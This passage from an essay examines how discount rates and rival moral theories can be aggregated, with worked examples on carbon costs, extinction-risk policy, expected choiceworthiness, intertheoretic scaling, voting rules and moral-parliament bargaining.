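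Self-doubt seems the better foundation, because someone who is unsure about ethics has a reason to allow for her own later conclusions. The argument from paternalism is weaker for δ, because Ben's judgement next year gives little weight to everyone who will live later. If Ann defers to him, she respects Ben at the expense of those people, and she chose a low δ for their sake.

### How the weights of persons change the result

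The choice of voters and their weights can matter a great deal in practice. Dong and colleagues averaged the social cost of carbon over the people in their 76-country survey, first counting everyone equally and then trying other ways of weighting countries.

| Weighting | Cost per ton of carbon at average preferences | Average of the costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | $5.4 | $30.5 | 5.6 |
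| One country, one vote | $6.7 | $34.0 | 5.1 |
| One dollar, one vote | $7.5 | $43.1 | 5.7 |
| More weight for poorer countries | $10.3 | $55.4 | 5.4 |

The ratio barely changes, but the average cost nearly doubles between the top row and the bottom one. The average rises when rich countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden get more weight, and also when poor countries such as Botswana and Ghana do. Dong and colleagues explain that some groups have very high figures and none has figures low enough to offset them, so changing the weights tends to raise the average.

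The average cost also depends on who is in the electorate. It is $39 for men and $30 for women, mainly because women's answers imply a higher η, and it is higher for younger people than for older people. The survey leaves out children and people not yet born, who would bear most of the damage.

None of these weightings is the market solution. Weighting countries by "one dollar, one vote" accounts for their income but not their residents' impatience. The market would also give no weight to people with a δ of zero, who help to push up the average in the survey.

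The averaged cost is also poor evidence of what people would vote for. Countries with higher figures tend to have higher carbon prices, but the figures have a weak negative correlation with the proportion of people willing to give 1% of their income to reduce emissions. Dong and colleagues suggest that answers about willingness to pay may reflect frustration with government policy. It could equally be that questions about personal patience don't reveal what people want governments to do.

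### Do the most patient rule the long run?

Suppose one person in a thousand has a δ of 1% and everyone else has one of 7%. If everyone has equal weight, that one person contributes more than half of the average discount factor for any date more than 115 years away. Including her makes welfare in year 200 count about 160 times as much as it would without her. Dong and colleagues describe the very long run under such rules as "a dictatorship of the patient".

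They also defend it, arguing that people with high discount rates have essentially no interest in the distant future, so the rule follows the preferences of those who do. This is reasonable if δ is a matter of taste. If Ben doesn't care what happens in 300 years, he loses nothing by letting Ann decide. But he may have a high δ because he believes that present people have a stronger moral claim than distant ones, and the rule then treats his conviction about who should make sacrifices as indifference.

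"Dictatorship" is accurate for some decisions and misleading for others. When the planner compares year 300 with year 320, Ann's preference settles the matter because Ben has discounted both dates to almost nothing. But when the planner compares today with year 300, the average discount factor is half of Ann's, so the planner would sacrifice only half as much today as Ann would. Ben's weight in the average limits present sacrifices however distant the benefit is. In the larger group, the one patient person can make the planner give up only a thousandth of what she would.

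The most patient person's dominance also depends on everyone having a constant discount rate. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) averages the discount factors of people whose impatience already declines. Each factor has the form 1/(1 + ht), where t is the delay and h measures how impatient the person is. Over long horizons, the group's h approaches the harmonic mean of the individual values rather than the lowest. If Ann's h is 1% and Ben's is 7%, the long-run value is 1.75%. Ben's discount factor never falls below one-seventh of Ann's, so he contributes at least an eighth of the total at any horizon.

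## What follows from weighting rival theories of population by their credibility?

One person can be as divided as Ann and Ben. Dana knows what a policy against extinction would cost and how far it would reduce the risk, but she can't decide whether it matters that future people come to exist. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. On one prominent proposal, she should treat moral theories like other hypotheses. She gives each theory a credence, then chooses the option with the highest average value across the theories, weighted by those credences.

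The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. If Dana's credence in theory j is P(Tⱼ), and option A has choiceworthiness cⱼ(A) on that theory, its expected choiceworthiness is

EC(A) = Σ P(Tⱼ) cⱼ(A)

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) describes a lottery winner who has 60% credence that her family comes first and 40% credence in an impartial theory. On the family theory, giving the money to relatives scores 60 and giving it to a malaria charity scores 40. On the impartial theory, the scores are 10 and 1,000. The expected choiceworthiness is 40 for the relatives and 424 for the charity, so under the rule she should choose the charity, although she thinks it is probably the wrong choice.

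### The case for the rule

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, support the rule with the case of Susan, a doctor with one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare counts as much as humans' and that it doesn't count at all.

| Option | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Value if chimpanzees don't count | Value if they count fully | Expected value |
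|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Susan is certain that splitting the vial is not the best option, because under each theory some other option is slightly better, but it would still be reckless not to split it.

Two simpler rules both exclude the split. Under the first, she follows the theory she finds most likely, and under the second, she chooses the option most likely to be right. The first rule's result also depends on how finely she divides the theories. Someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival would follow utilitarianism, but if she then learned that utilitarianism comes in two versions and gave each 30%, she would follow the rival. The second rule can lead someone through a series of exchanges to an option that every theory ranks below the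 one she started with.

MacAskill and Ord also argue that people should normally handle uncertainty the same way whether it concerns facts or ethics. Suppose Sophie is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is a person. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about the facts of what chickens can experience or the ethical question of what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt required different rules, she would have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken. People who haven't looked up the thousandth digit of π can bet on it sensibly even though it could not have been different, so it doesn't matter that moral truths, if there are any, could not have been different either.

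This is a good argument for using one decision theory for facts and values. But the rule only works if the theories measure how much better one option is than another on a common scale. MacAskill and Ord accept that some theories have no common scale, and suggest that total and average utilitarianism may be an example.

### Gamma discounting as a special case

Suppose Dana is unsure only about δ, and a policy changes welfare by uₜ in year t. If the right rate is δⱼ, the policy is worth Σₜ exp(−δⱼt) uₜ. Averaging over her credences gives

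EC = Σₜ [Σⱼ P(δⱼ) exp(−δⱼt)] uₜ = Σₜ A(t) uₜ

The term in square brackets is the average discount factor, weighted by her credences instead of by numbers of economists. If her credences follow a gamma distribution, A(t) is Weitzman's [β/(β+t)]^α.

Expected choiceworthiness therefore gives a reason to average discount factors, at least for someone unsure which δ is right. But it doesn't provide the unit of measurement, so the calculation has to assume that a unit of welfare today counts the same on every view. If a unit in year 100 counted the same instead, the impatient views would have far more influence, as with Ann and Ben. And if Dana changed the unit every year so that welfare in the current year always counted the same on every view, she would reverse her plans for the forest, as Ann and Ben's planner did.

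Like the one patient person in a thousand, a patient view with low credence can justify only a small sacrifice for any single year. Its influence comes from the sum over many years. In population ethics, a theory can become influential in the same way when its effects are summed over many people.

### Why large populations favour the total view

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, apply the rule to theories of population. They show that if a person has any credence above zero in the total view, the option that is best on that view eventually has the highest expected value as the number of lives at stake grows.

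In the simplest case, one person with a welfare of 10 is added to a population of N people whose average welfare is 50. On the total view, adding her is a gain of 10 units, whatever N is. On the average view, it is a loss of 40/(N + 1), which shrinks as N grows. Suppose Dana has 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view, and counts one unit of average welfare as equal to a million units of total welfare. Adding the newcomer is then an improvement in expectation once N exceeds about 396 million. There is such a threshold for any fixed exchange rate, though its size depends on the rate.

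But the exchange rate must not change with N. Dana might think the two views should assign the same value to giving everyone alive one more unit of welfare. One unit of average welfare would then be worth N units of total welfare, so the loss on the average view would stay close to 40 and her 99% credence would decide the matter. Greaves and Ord state the condition openly, but it excludes this natural way of comparing the two views.

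Their other two cases are closer to the choices in a catastrophe model. In one, an action slightly improves the lives of people alive now but might cause human extinction. In the other, people alive now make a sacrifice so that later generations can settle other planets. In the table, the first and third columns of results show what happens when the existing population or the possible future population grows.

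 The column between them gives the reason.

| View | Gain or loss from adding one person with a good but below-average life | Reason | Gain or loss from preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | stays at her own welfare | every good life adds its full welfare | grows without limit |
| Average | shrinks to zero | an average can move only so far | levels off |
| Variable-value | shrinks to zero | each extra life counts for less as numbers rise | levels off |
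| Person-affecting | zero | she does not exist yet | stays fixed |

Variable-value views were meant to follow the total view in small populations and the average view in large ones. Splitting credence between the total and average views has the opposite effect, because the total view then determines the result when populations are large.

The result covers only theories that quantify how much better one outcome is than another, rank every pair of outcomes without cycles, and give an outcome the same value whether or not it is the one that happens. Greaves and Ord call this "a serious restriction", and it excludes several theories that philosophers defend.

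Critical-level views have the same influence as the total view because they also value each extra life by a fixed amount. The rule combines them with the total view into a single critical-level view, whose threshold is the average of the separate thresholds, weighted by credence. If Dana has 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical level of 50, the rule treats her as having 50% credence in a critical level of 10. The combined view favours a large future only if later lives have welfare above that threshold, and it favours extinction if they fall below it.

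A result about ever larger populations might never matter in practice, so Greaves and Ord also give a numerical example. They assume that the total view and a person-affecting view put the same value on improving the life of somebody already alive. If humanity can expect another million years with 7 billion people per century, 70 trillion people are still to come. Suppose everyone alive gives up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to reduce the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. The sacrifice is equivalent to 7 million lives, and the expected gain on the total view is 700 million. The net gain on that view is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view, so a credence in the total view about 1% as large as the credence in the person-affecting view is enough to favour the sacrifice.

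Their figures give a ratio of 100 million for settling 100,000 planets. The ratio would still be about 50 with only ten settlements lasting a thousand years each.

These estimates depend on forecasts as well as ethics. In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, Alexandrie and Eden accept the total view but dispute the assumption that population would recover fully from any catastrophe short of extinction. If it did not recover fully, smaller catastrophes could also lead to vastly fewer future lives, and efforts to prevent them would compete for the same money.

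### A policy that reduces extinction risk

Suppose a policy sacrifices the equivalent of 100 million present lives and cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Dana has 95% credence in a person-affecting view, on which 8 billion lives are at stake, and 5% in a total view, on which 10 trillion are. A present life counts the same on both views.

| View | Credence | Expected gain (lives) | Cost (lives) | Net value (lives) | Contribution to expected value |
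|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 95% | 80 million | 100 million | −20 million | −19 million |
| Total | 5% | 100 billion | 100 million | +99.9 billion | +4,995 million |

The expected value is a gain of about 4.98 billion lives, all of it from the total view, which Dana thinks has a one-in-twenty chance of being right. Under the rule, she should reject the policy only if her credence in that view is below one in 5,000. If 10,000 trillion lives were at stake, the threshold would be one in 5 million.

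With Dana's original credences, the policy would also pass under the rule if it did harm equivalent to the loss of up to about 5.1 billion present lives, more than 60% of everyone alive. On the view she thinks 95% likely, the policy would save an expected 80 million lives in return.

This total view has a δ of zero. Suppose the 10 trillion future lives begin at a steady rate of 80 million a year, over about 125,000 years. At δ = 0.5%, the median answer in Drupp and colleagues' survey, they count for only about 16 billion. The policy's net value on the total view falls to 140 million lives, and the expected value across both views becomes a loss of 12 million. But if Dana splits her 5% evenly between δ = 0.5% and δ = 0, her 2.5% credence in the total view with δ = 0 is enough to return the expected value to a gain of about 2.5 billion.

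Greaves and Ord mention that a group whose members disagree could use the same approach. If 95 advisers held the person-affecting view and five held the total view, and the group treated those proportions as credences, the view held by the five would determine the group's decision.

### When a large future counts against survival

In Greaves and Ord's cases, no rival view has opposing stakes that grow as fast as the total view's. They mention a "Reverse Total View", which reverses the sign of every value, and dismiss it as completely implausible. They also doubt that any serious theory, apart from critical-level views with a high threshold, implies that extinction gets better as the possible future grows.

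Many people accept the Asymmetry, which Teruji Thomas describes in *The asymmetry, uncertainty, and the long term* as the view that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but need not create good ones. If a fixed proportion of future lives will be bad, a larger population contains more bad lives, which strengthens the case against survival on this view. Suppose one future life in ten is as bad as the others are good. For every ten lives, the total view subtracts the bad life from the nine good ones and counts a net gain of eight, while the asymmetric view counts only the bad life, a loss of one. The two views would therefore cancel out if we had about eight times as much credence in the asymmetric view as in the total view.

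A negative view, which gives suffering much more weight than happiness, can have stakes as large as the total view's. Suppose that on such a view Dana's policy counts as a loss of 99.9 billion lives. She keeps her 5% credence in the total view and divides the rest between the negative view and the person-affecting view.

| Credence in the negative view | Credence in the person-affecting view | Expected value of the policy (lives) |
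|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | +4.98 billion |
| 4% | 91% | +0.98 billion |
| 5% | 90% | −0.02 billion |
| 6% | 89% | −1.02 billion |

The result now depends on whether Dana finds the total view slightly more or slightly less credible than the negative view. Few people can state such credences to within a percentage point, and the theory she thinks about 90% likely matters only when the other two almost cancel each other out.

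Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that the case for reducing extinction risk depends largely on whether, and by how much, survival is good. An essay by the Sentience Institute says that prioritising extinction risk assumes that the expected value of survival and space colonisation is "highly positive". A defender of this priority could reply that most people think extinction would be very bad, which is a reason to give negative views less credence than the total view. The defender could add that survivors can reconsider, while extinction is permanent. But Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, considers the value of keeping that option open "neither clearly positive, nor big".

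### Is the rule fanatical?

The most common objection is that an improbable theory can determine the rule's verdict if its stakes are high enough. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, compares this to Nick Bostrom's story of Pascal's Mugging. An unarmed mugger promises his victim an astronomical reward in return for her wallet. She almost certainly won't get the reward, but if it is large enough, its expected value exceeds that of the wallet. In the same way, a moral theory with astronomical stakes can outweigh more probable theories. Makins calls this swamping and points out that it comes from the same sensitivity to stakes that makes the rule attractive.

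Infinite stakes cause a worse problem. If someone gives some credence to a theory on which lying is infinitely bad and some to a theory on which it is infinitely good, the expected value of lying is undefined. MacAskill and Ord admit that this "simply breaks" the rule. They reject the suggestion that people should give such theories zero credence, because then no evidence could change a person's mind about them.

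Their main reply is that expected value has the same trouble with uncertainty about ordinary facts, so whatever solves the problem there will solve it for ethics too. Baker doubts this. One popular solution puts an upper limit on a rational person's utility, so that no reward can be large enough to make the mugger's offer worth taking. But Dana can't put a limit on the total view, because on that view every additional happy life adds as much as the last. She could adopt a different theory that has a limit, but the unlimited one could still dominate as long as she kept some credence in it.

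In *In defence of fanaticism*, Hayden Wilkinson (2020) considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives. He argues that rejecting the gamble no matter how large the prize has even stranger consequences than accepting it. He shows that rejecting it would make people's choices absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in the odds, or make them depend on background uncertainty that should be irrelevant.

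Someone might instead ignore very small probabilities, such as those below one in a trillion. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (2025), a blog post by Bentham's Bulldog, contrasts this approach with fanaticism. Its title points to a further difficulty. Someone who is unsure which of the two is right, and averages over them, gives fanaticism an advantage because its stakes are larger. The expected-choiceworthiness rule therefore can't easily limit its own fanaticism.

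A cutoff at one in a trillion would make no difference to Dana, because her 5% credence and the one-point cut in risk are both far larger than that. Greaves and Ord use this point to defend the rule. People sensibly insure their homes although they will probably never make a claim, and Greaves and Ord think an honest enquirer should have at least about 1% credence in the total view. They contrast this with a tiny credence that it is good to set cats on fire for fun, which should not guide anybody's actions.

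The comparison with insurance works well for a credence of 5% but much less well near the one-in-5,000 threshold. Insurers can count fires, but Dana has no similar data for judging whether her credence should be one in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

Greaves and Ord are more troubled by a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. However good a world is, some vast population ranks higher under the rule, even though its members' lives barely exceed the combined critical level. This holds for any nonzero credence in the total and critical-level views, and they accept that the result resembles the mugging. They would change the rule only for extreme cases, which would leave its verdict on extinction risk intact. They concede that rejecting the rule because of that verdict is not unreasonable, though anyone who does so needs another way to decide.

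Makins proposes to keep the averaging but change what is averaged. Dana would ask how much she would want an option if a theory were true, taking into account her own interests and anything else she cares about, rather than how valuable the option is on that theory. Suppose she would want the policy ten times as strongly if the total view were true as she would want to avoid it if the person-affecting view were true. Her credences of 5% and 95% then give 0.5 in favour and 0.95 against, so she rejects the policy.

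But Makins allows that a person's desires may match the theories exactly. Someone with such desires would want the policy about 5,000 times as strongly on the total view, so the total view would dominate again. The proposal therefore helps only people whose desires grow more slowly than the number of lives at stake. It is also hard to apply to public policy, because the result would depend on whose desires the government used.

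## What if moral theories share no common scale?

Dana's 5% credence in the total view led her to adopt the policy only because she counted a present life equally on both views. Suppose she instead treats the gap between adopting and rejecting the policy as the same size on each view, say one unit. Adopting it then has an expected value of 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9, so with the same credences she should now reject it. The number of future lives no longer matters, so she would reject the policy whether that number was 10 trillion or 10,000 trillion, unless her credence in the total view exceeded 50%.

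### Why the unit is open

A moral theory can determine the relative sizes of the differences in value between options. If it ranks B exactly level with a coin toss between A and C, the difference between A and B equals the difference between B and C. Any theory whose ranking of gambles satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility allows such comparisons. But multiplying all the theory's values by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the ranking unchanged. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord explain in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that each theory's unit is therefore arbitrary, so the rankings alone can't show whether a difference in value on one theory is larger than a difference on another.

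The added constant cancels when Dana compares two options, but k doesn't. Let k be the worth of a life on the total view, measured in lives on the person-affecting view. In millions of lives, the expected value of the policy is

EC = 0.05 × 99,900k − 0.95 × 20 = 4,995k − 19

This is positive if k is above 1/263. Dana's original calculation used k = 1, and equal gaps imply k = 1/4,995. She therefore needs only a reason to think that k is above or below 1/263, not an exact scale.

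Uncertainty about facts rarely raises this problem. Someone who doesn't know whether it will rain judges both possibilities by the same standard, whereas Dana is unsure about the standard itself. Makins distinguishes two problems. The reference problem is that theories may have such different conceptions of moral value that no third theory can translate between them. The scale problem is that even if theories share a conception, nothing in them establishes how their units compare. Some moral codes don't define how much better one option is than another. The Ten Commandments don't rank options at all, and MacAskill and colleagues read Kant as ranking murder below lying without measuring how much worse it is.

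Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, hold that what people ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, however likely they think each theory is. In *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty* (2015), Riedener answers with the example of a man who could relieve someone's mild pain with a pill that may be lethal poison. If the pill is in fact a painkiller, giving it has the better outcome, but given what he knows, it is better not to. Riedener thinks both kinds of judgement also make sense when the uncertainty is moral. That seems right and shows that Dana has a real question, but it doesn't show that an average answers it.

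### Equal range

Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. He argued that this was fair between theories, by analogy with elections that count every vote equally however strongly the voters feel. With two options, his proposal is the same as the equal-gap calculation. Any other way of equalising the spread also gives the same result, because there is only one gap.

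To tell the methods apart, suppose Dana can also choose a modest policy that keeps only the cheapest measures. It cuts the risk of extinction by three-quarters of a percentage point and costs the equivalent of 60.5 million present lives.

| Option | Net value, person-affecting view (lives) | Net value, total view (lives) |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0 | 0 |
| Modest policy | −0.5 million | +74.9 billion |
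| Full policy | −20 million | +99.9 billion |

If each view's best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0, the modest policy scores 0.975 on the person-affecting view and 0.75 on the total view. Its expected score is 0.964, compared with 0.95 for no policy and 0.05 for the full policy, so Dana chooses the modest policy.

This compromise depends on the full policy being on the list, even though Dana was not going to choose it. Without it, the modest policy becomes the worst option on the person-affecting view, its score falls to 0.05, and she prefers no policy. A lobbyist for the modest policy could get her to choose it just by adding a costly alternative that nobody intends to adopt.

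Equal range also ignores how much is at stake on each theory. If the full policy were the only alternative to doing nothing and led to 80,000,001 deaths, it would be worse by one life on the person-affecting view. Dana would still reject it under equal range, despite an expected gain of 99.9 billion lives on the total view. Andrew Sepielli objected more generally that, under Lockhart's rule, a decision can't be more important on one theory than on another.

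Scaling each theory once, over all conceivable options, avoids both problems but creates others. The total view has no upper limit, so it has no best option to set equal to another theory's best. MacAskill and colleagues also describe someone with 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from 10 billion people forced to live in agony to 10 billion lives saved. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which every lie is about as wrong as anything can be. Equal range treats a lie on the absolutist theory as about as bad as the 10 billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one, so even 1% credence is enough to make it wrong for her to lie to a murderer at the door to save her family.

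### Equal variance

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean. The adjusted value of option A is

(c(A) − mean of c) / standard deviation of c

They want to give theories with equal credence equal influence, and they offer two arguments that this formula does so. The first, a geometric argument, treats the values a theory assigns to three options as the coordinates of a point in space. Theories that rate all the options equally lie along a line. A theory on that line has no influence on the decision, so distance from the line is a natural measure of influence. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values, so giving all theories the same standard deviation puts them equally far from the line.

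The second argument adapts voting power. Suppose nobody knows how credence will be divided among the theories. A tiny increase in credence in one theory will sometimes change the decision, and the improvement can be measured by that theory's own values. Owen Cotton-Barratt proved that equalising the variance is the only consistent way to make the expected improvement the same for every theory.

The rule handles the lie better. The absolutist theory puts nearly all options at the top or bottom of its scale, which gives it a high variance for its range, so equalising the variance shrinks the gaps between its options. In Dana's case, k is about 1/4,560 and she again chooses the modest policy, but she also abandons it again if the full policy is no longer available. MacAskill and colleagues admit this defect and are unsure how serious it is. They accept it mainly because nobody could work out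 a theory's variance over every conceivable option.

The rule goes wrong when two theories differ only in that one counts more beings than the other. Suppose someone believes that only humans matter, then comes to believe that animals matter too, at half the value of a human. The possible worlds are an empty one, one with 100 humans, and one with 100 humans and 800 animals. Their values are 0, 100 and 100 on the first theory and 0, 100 and 500 on the second. Equalising the variance makes a human life count only 22% as much on the second theory as on the first, although she changed her mind only about animals.

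MacAskill and colleagues conclude from cases like this that equal variance does not describe how theories compare. They recommend it only for theories that can't be compared, and they think Dana's two views can be. An analyst who used equal variance to reject the full policy would be applying it where MacAskill and colleagues think a better scale exists.

### Scales fixed by agreement

That better scale comes from what the theories share. The person-affecting and total views agree about how good it is to help people alive now, but disagree about who else counts. The natural approach is to give present lives the same value on both views, as Dana first did. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the total view will then usually dominate.

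They deny that this is a reason to change the scale. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. Nobody would have responded by treating the end of the world as less bad. This is a good argument against shrinking a theory's stakes merely because they are large, but it assumes that both theories already share a scale.

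Agreement between moral theories doesn't always give them a common scale. Suppose a utilitarian values lives by their length, while a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the worse off, values them by the square root of their length. A drug would give each of two people of the same age nine more years. Both theorists agree that saving both people is twice as good as saving one, so we could try to match their scales by setting the value of saving one person equal on both. If the patients are 16, saving one adds 9 units for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units. If they are 64, saving one still adds 9 units for the utilitarian but only about 0.54 for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit is worth about 17 utilitarian units.

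The total and average views raise the same problem. If an analyst scales them to match in a world with one inhabitant, the total view dominates in a world of billions, as in Greaves and Ord's result. If she scales them to match in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view dominates in a world of billions.

Christian Tarsney looks for agreement about kinds of reasons instead of particular cases. If two theories both value beauty, for example, a person should assume that beauty matters equally on both unless she has an explanation for a difference. MacAskill and colleagues object that this requires people to hold beliefs about how theories compare, which a sceptic says they need not do. The objection is fair if Tarsney's proposal is meant to answer the sceptic, but it matters less to someone like Dana, who already believes that her reasons to help present people are the same on both views.

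Even Dana could become less sure. MacAskill and colleagues describe a woman who values her family and friends more than strangers, then decides that everyone matters equally. She may have raised the value she places on strangers to match that of her family and friends, or lowered the value she places on her family and friends to match that of strangers. Both changes rank her options the same way, but the stakes are higher after the first. Dana could likewise reach the total view by deciding that future people have claims as strong as those she gave present people, or that present people's claims were never that strong.

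MacAskill and colleagues suggest dividing credence among these higher- and lower-stakes versions of a theory. That would do little to reduce the total view's influence. Suppose Dana, who has 5% credence in the total view, thinks that if it is true, there is a 2% chance that k = 1 and a 98% chance that k = 1/5,000. The average k is then about 1/50. The full policy beats no policy if k is above 1/263 and beats the modest policy if k is above about 1/67, so Dana adopts the full policy. The largest scale has the most influence on this average, much as the lowest rate dominates an average of discount factors.

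### Reading the scale from Dana's choices

Stefan Riedener, in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, starts from judgements about what is best under uncertainty and derives a common scale from them, rather than finding the scale first. These judgements, and the theories themselves, must satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The judgements must also meet a Pareto condition, by which A is better than B under uncertainty if at least one theory with positive probability ranks A higher and none ranks it lower. Riedener proves that the judgements then match a ranking by expected value across theories, on a scale that is unique except for the choice of one unit and one zero point shared by all the theories.

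In Dana's case, the scale depends on the credence p in the total view at which she would find the full policy exactly as good as doing nothing:

k = [(1 − p)/p] × 20/99,900

If p is 50%, k is 1/4,995, the same as when the gaps are set equal. If p is about one in 5,000, k is 1, the same as when present lives are given equal value. The theorem shows that a coherent person uses some scale, whether or not she has thought about it, but it doesn't show which scale she should use.

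MacAskill and colleagues object that this kind of account gets the explanation backwards. We usually start with an idea of how much is at stake and judge from that whether a person should take a moral risk seriously. Riedener's account can answer this objection because he presents it as a way of giving the comparisons a precise meaning. But it will not help Dana if she is using the scale to decide what to choose.

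In his thesis, Riedener also argues that comparisons between theories are generally possible but that some plausible theories may not compare precisely, and he extends the theorem to cover such cases. Dana might be able to say only that k is between 1/1,000 and 1. Since 1/263 falls within that range, she could not rank the full policy against doing nothing.

### Acting on the favourite theory, and voting

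Dana could avoid the question of scale by following the theory she finds most credible. Edward Gracely recommended this because he thought comparing an act's importance across rival theories was meaningless. With 95% credence in the person-affecting view, she would adopt neither policy.

This rule works less well when credence is more evenly divided. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a judge who is very confident that a murder suspect is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot and kill people if she acquits him.

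| Theory | Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 35% | convict | retrial | acquit |
| Common-sense | 34% | retrial | acquit | convict |
| Deontological | 31% | acquit | retrial | convict |

Convicting is the best option on the theory she finds most plausible, but the worst on theories that together hold 65% of her credence. A retrial is first or second best on every theory.

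The Borda rule, a voting method that MacAskill and colleagues recommend for theories that only rank options, selects the retrial. Each of the three options gets two points for every theory that ranks it first, one for every theory that ranks it second and none for a last place. Weighting the points by credence in each theory gives 1.34 for the retrial, 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction.

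Many voting theorists prefer methods that always elect the option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. MacAskill and colleagues reject all of these methods because, unlike the Borda rule, they can switch to an option that a theory ranks lower when that theory's credence rises. In one of their examples, this happens when a theory's credence rises from 1/16 to 1/4.

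But the Borda rule's result depends on how someone counts the options. In another of their examples, a bystander can divert a runaway train with a switch, push a man in front of it or do nothing, and the rule favours the switch. If the switch has two positions that divert the train in the same way, and the bystander counts them as separate options, the rule favours doing nothing. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a size, so that the two positions share the size of the original switch option. This works, but somebody has to decide how large each option is.

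The Borda rule is also insensitive to stakes. Dana's two views rank her three options in opposite orders, so the modest policy comes second on both and the top option on the more credible view wins. She adopts neither policy, although the modest one is only slightly worse than adopting neither on the person-affecting view.

### A parliament of theories

Newberry and Ord (2021) propose choosing whatever a parliament would choose if each moral theory had delegates in proportion to its credence. In Dana's parliament, 95 of the 100 delegates would represent the person-affecting view. Under majority voting they would win every time and have no reason to compromise, so Newberry and Ord's preferred version uses proportional chances voting, in which an option with 5% of the votes has a 5% chance of winning.

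If Dana's delegates vote without negotiating, there is a 95% chance of no policy and a 5% chance of the full policy. On the person-affecting view, that lottery has an expected loss of 1 million lives, while the modest policy loses only half a million. On the total view, the lottery has an expected gain of 5 billion lives, while the modest policy gains 74.9 billion. Both groups would therefore do better by agreeing on the modest policy, and they can see this without comparing a life on one view with a life on the other.

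The two sides might still agree on something else. The majority could offer a one-in-six chance of the modest policy, which is also better than the lottery on both views. The result depends on how well each side bargains, so the parliament needs an account of bargaining as well as a voting rule.

The result also depends on how many decisions the delegates negotiate together. Suppose they must also settle a health budget on which 400 million lives are at stake on the person-affecting view. The total view's delegates, who are the minority, could offer to give up their 5% chance of deciding the budget if the majority accepts the full policy. On the person-affecting view, the trade gains an expected 20 million lives on the budget and loses 19 million on the policy. The total view's delegates would gain about 95 billion lives on the policy, so they should be eager to trade unless the budget matters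 nearly as much to them. Dana would then adopt the full policy, even though the same credences led her to the modest one when she considered the policy alone.

### Nash bargaining

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt examine a more exact version, in which the theories bargain according to a formula from the mathematician John Nash. Each theory i has credence pᵢ and gives option x the value uᵢ(x). The disagreement point gives the value dᵢ that the theory assigns to what happens if there is no deal. Among the options that no theory ranks below the disagreement point, the credence-weighted version of the formula selects the one that maximises

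Π (uᵢ(x) − dᵢ)^pᵢ

Multiplying all of one theory's values by k multiplies this product by k to the power pᵢ for every option, so the same option wins. Adding a constant to all of a theory's values also changes nothing, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. The formula therefore uses the size of the gaps between each theory's values but works without a common scale.

The result depends instead on the disagreement point. If failure to agree means no policy, the person-affecting view rules out both policies, because each is worse than nothing on that view. This would hold even if Dana's credence in the view were only 1%. If the disagreement point is each theory's own worst option, doing nothing yields no gain on the total view and the full policy yields no gain on the person-affecting view. Either zero makes the whole product zero, so the modest policy is chosen. But any theory with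 some credence, however small, can then rule out its worst option. A third possible disagreement point is the lottery that results when the delegates fail to agree, and only the modest policy is better than that lottery on both views.

Allowing lotteries as final choices changes some of these results. With the delegates' lottery as the disagreement point, the formula would give the modest policy only about a 16% chance and give the remaining probability to having no policy. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider bargaining less prone to fanaticism than maximising expected choiceworthiness, but tentatively conclude that maximising expected choiceworthiness is the better approach.

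The next table applies the rules to Dana's original credences, assuming that she must choose one option outright.

| Rule | Choice among all three options | Choice if the full policy is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, present lives count equally | full policy | modest policy |
| Equal range | modest policy | no policy |
| Equal variance | modest policy | no policy |
| Favourite theory | no policy | no policy |
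| Borda rule | no policy | no policy |
| Nash bargaining, starting from no policy | no policy | no policy |
| Nash bargaining, starting from each theory's worst option | modest policy | tie |

Dana's credences and her estimates of the lives at stake are the same in every row. Someone who knew only her credences couldn't tell whether she should choose the full policy, the modest one or neither.

### The Moral Parliament Tool

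Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a Moral Parliament Tool that lets donors compare such rules. The user chooses how many delegates each worldview has and which projects they can fund. The tool scores every project for each worldview, based on what the project promotes, how much that matters under that worldview and how large the project's effects are. The user can apply several rules to the same scores, including following the favourite theory, maximising expected choiceworthiness, Borda voting and Nash bargaining.

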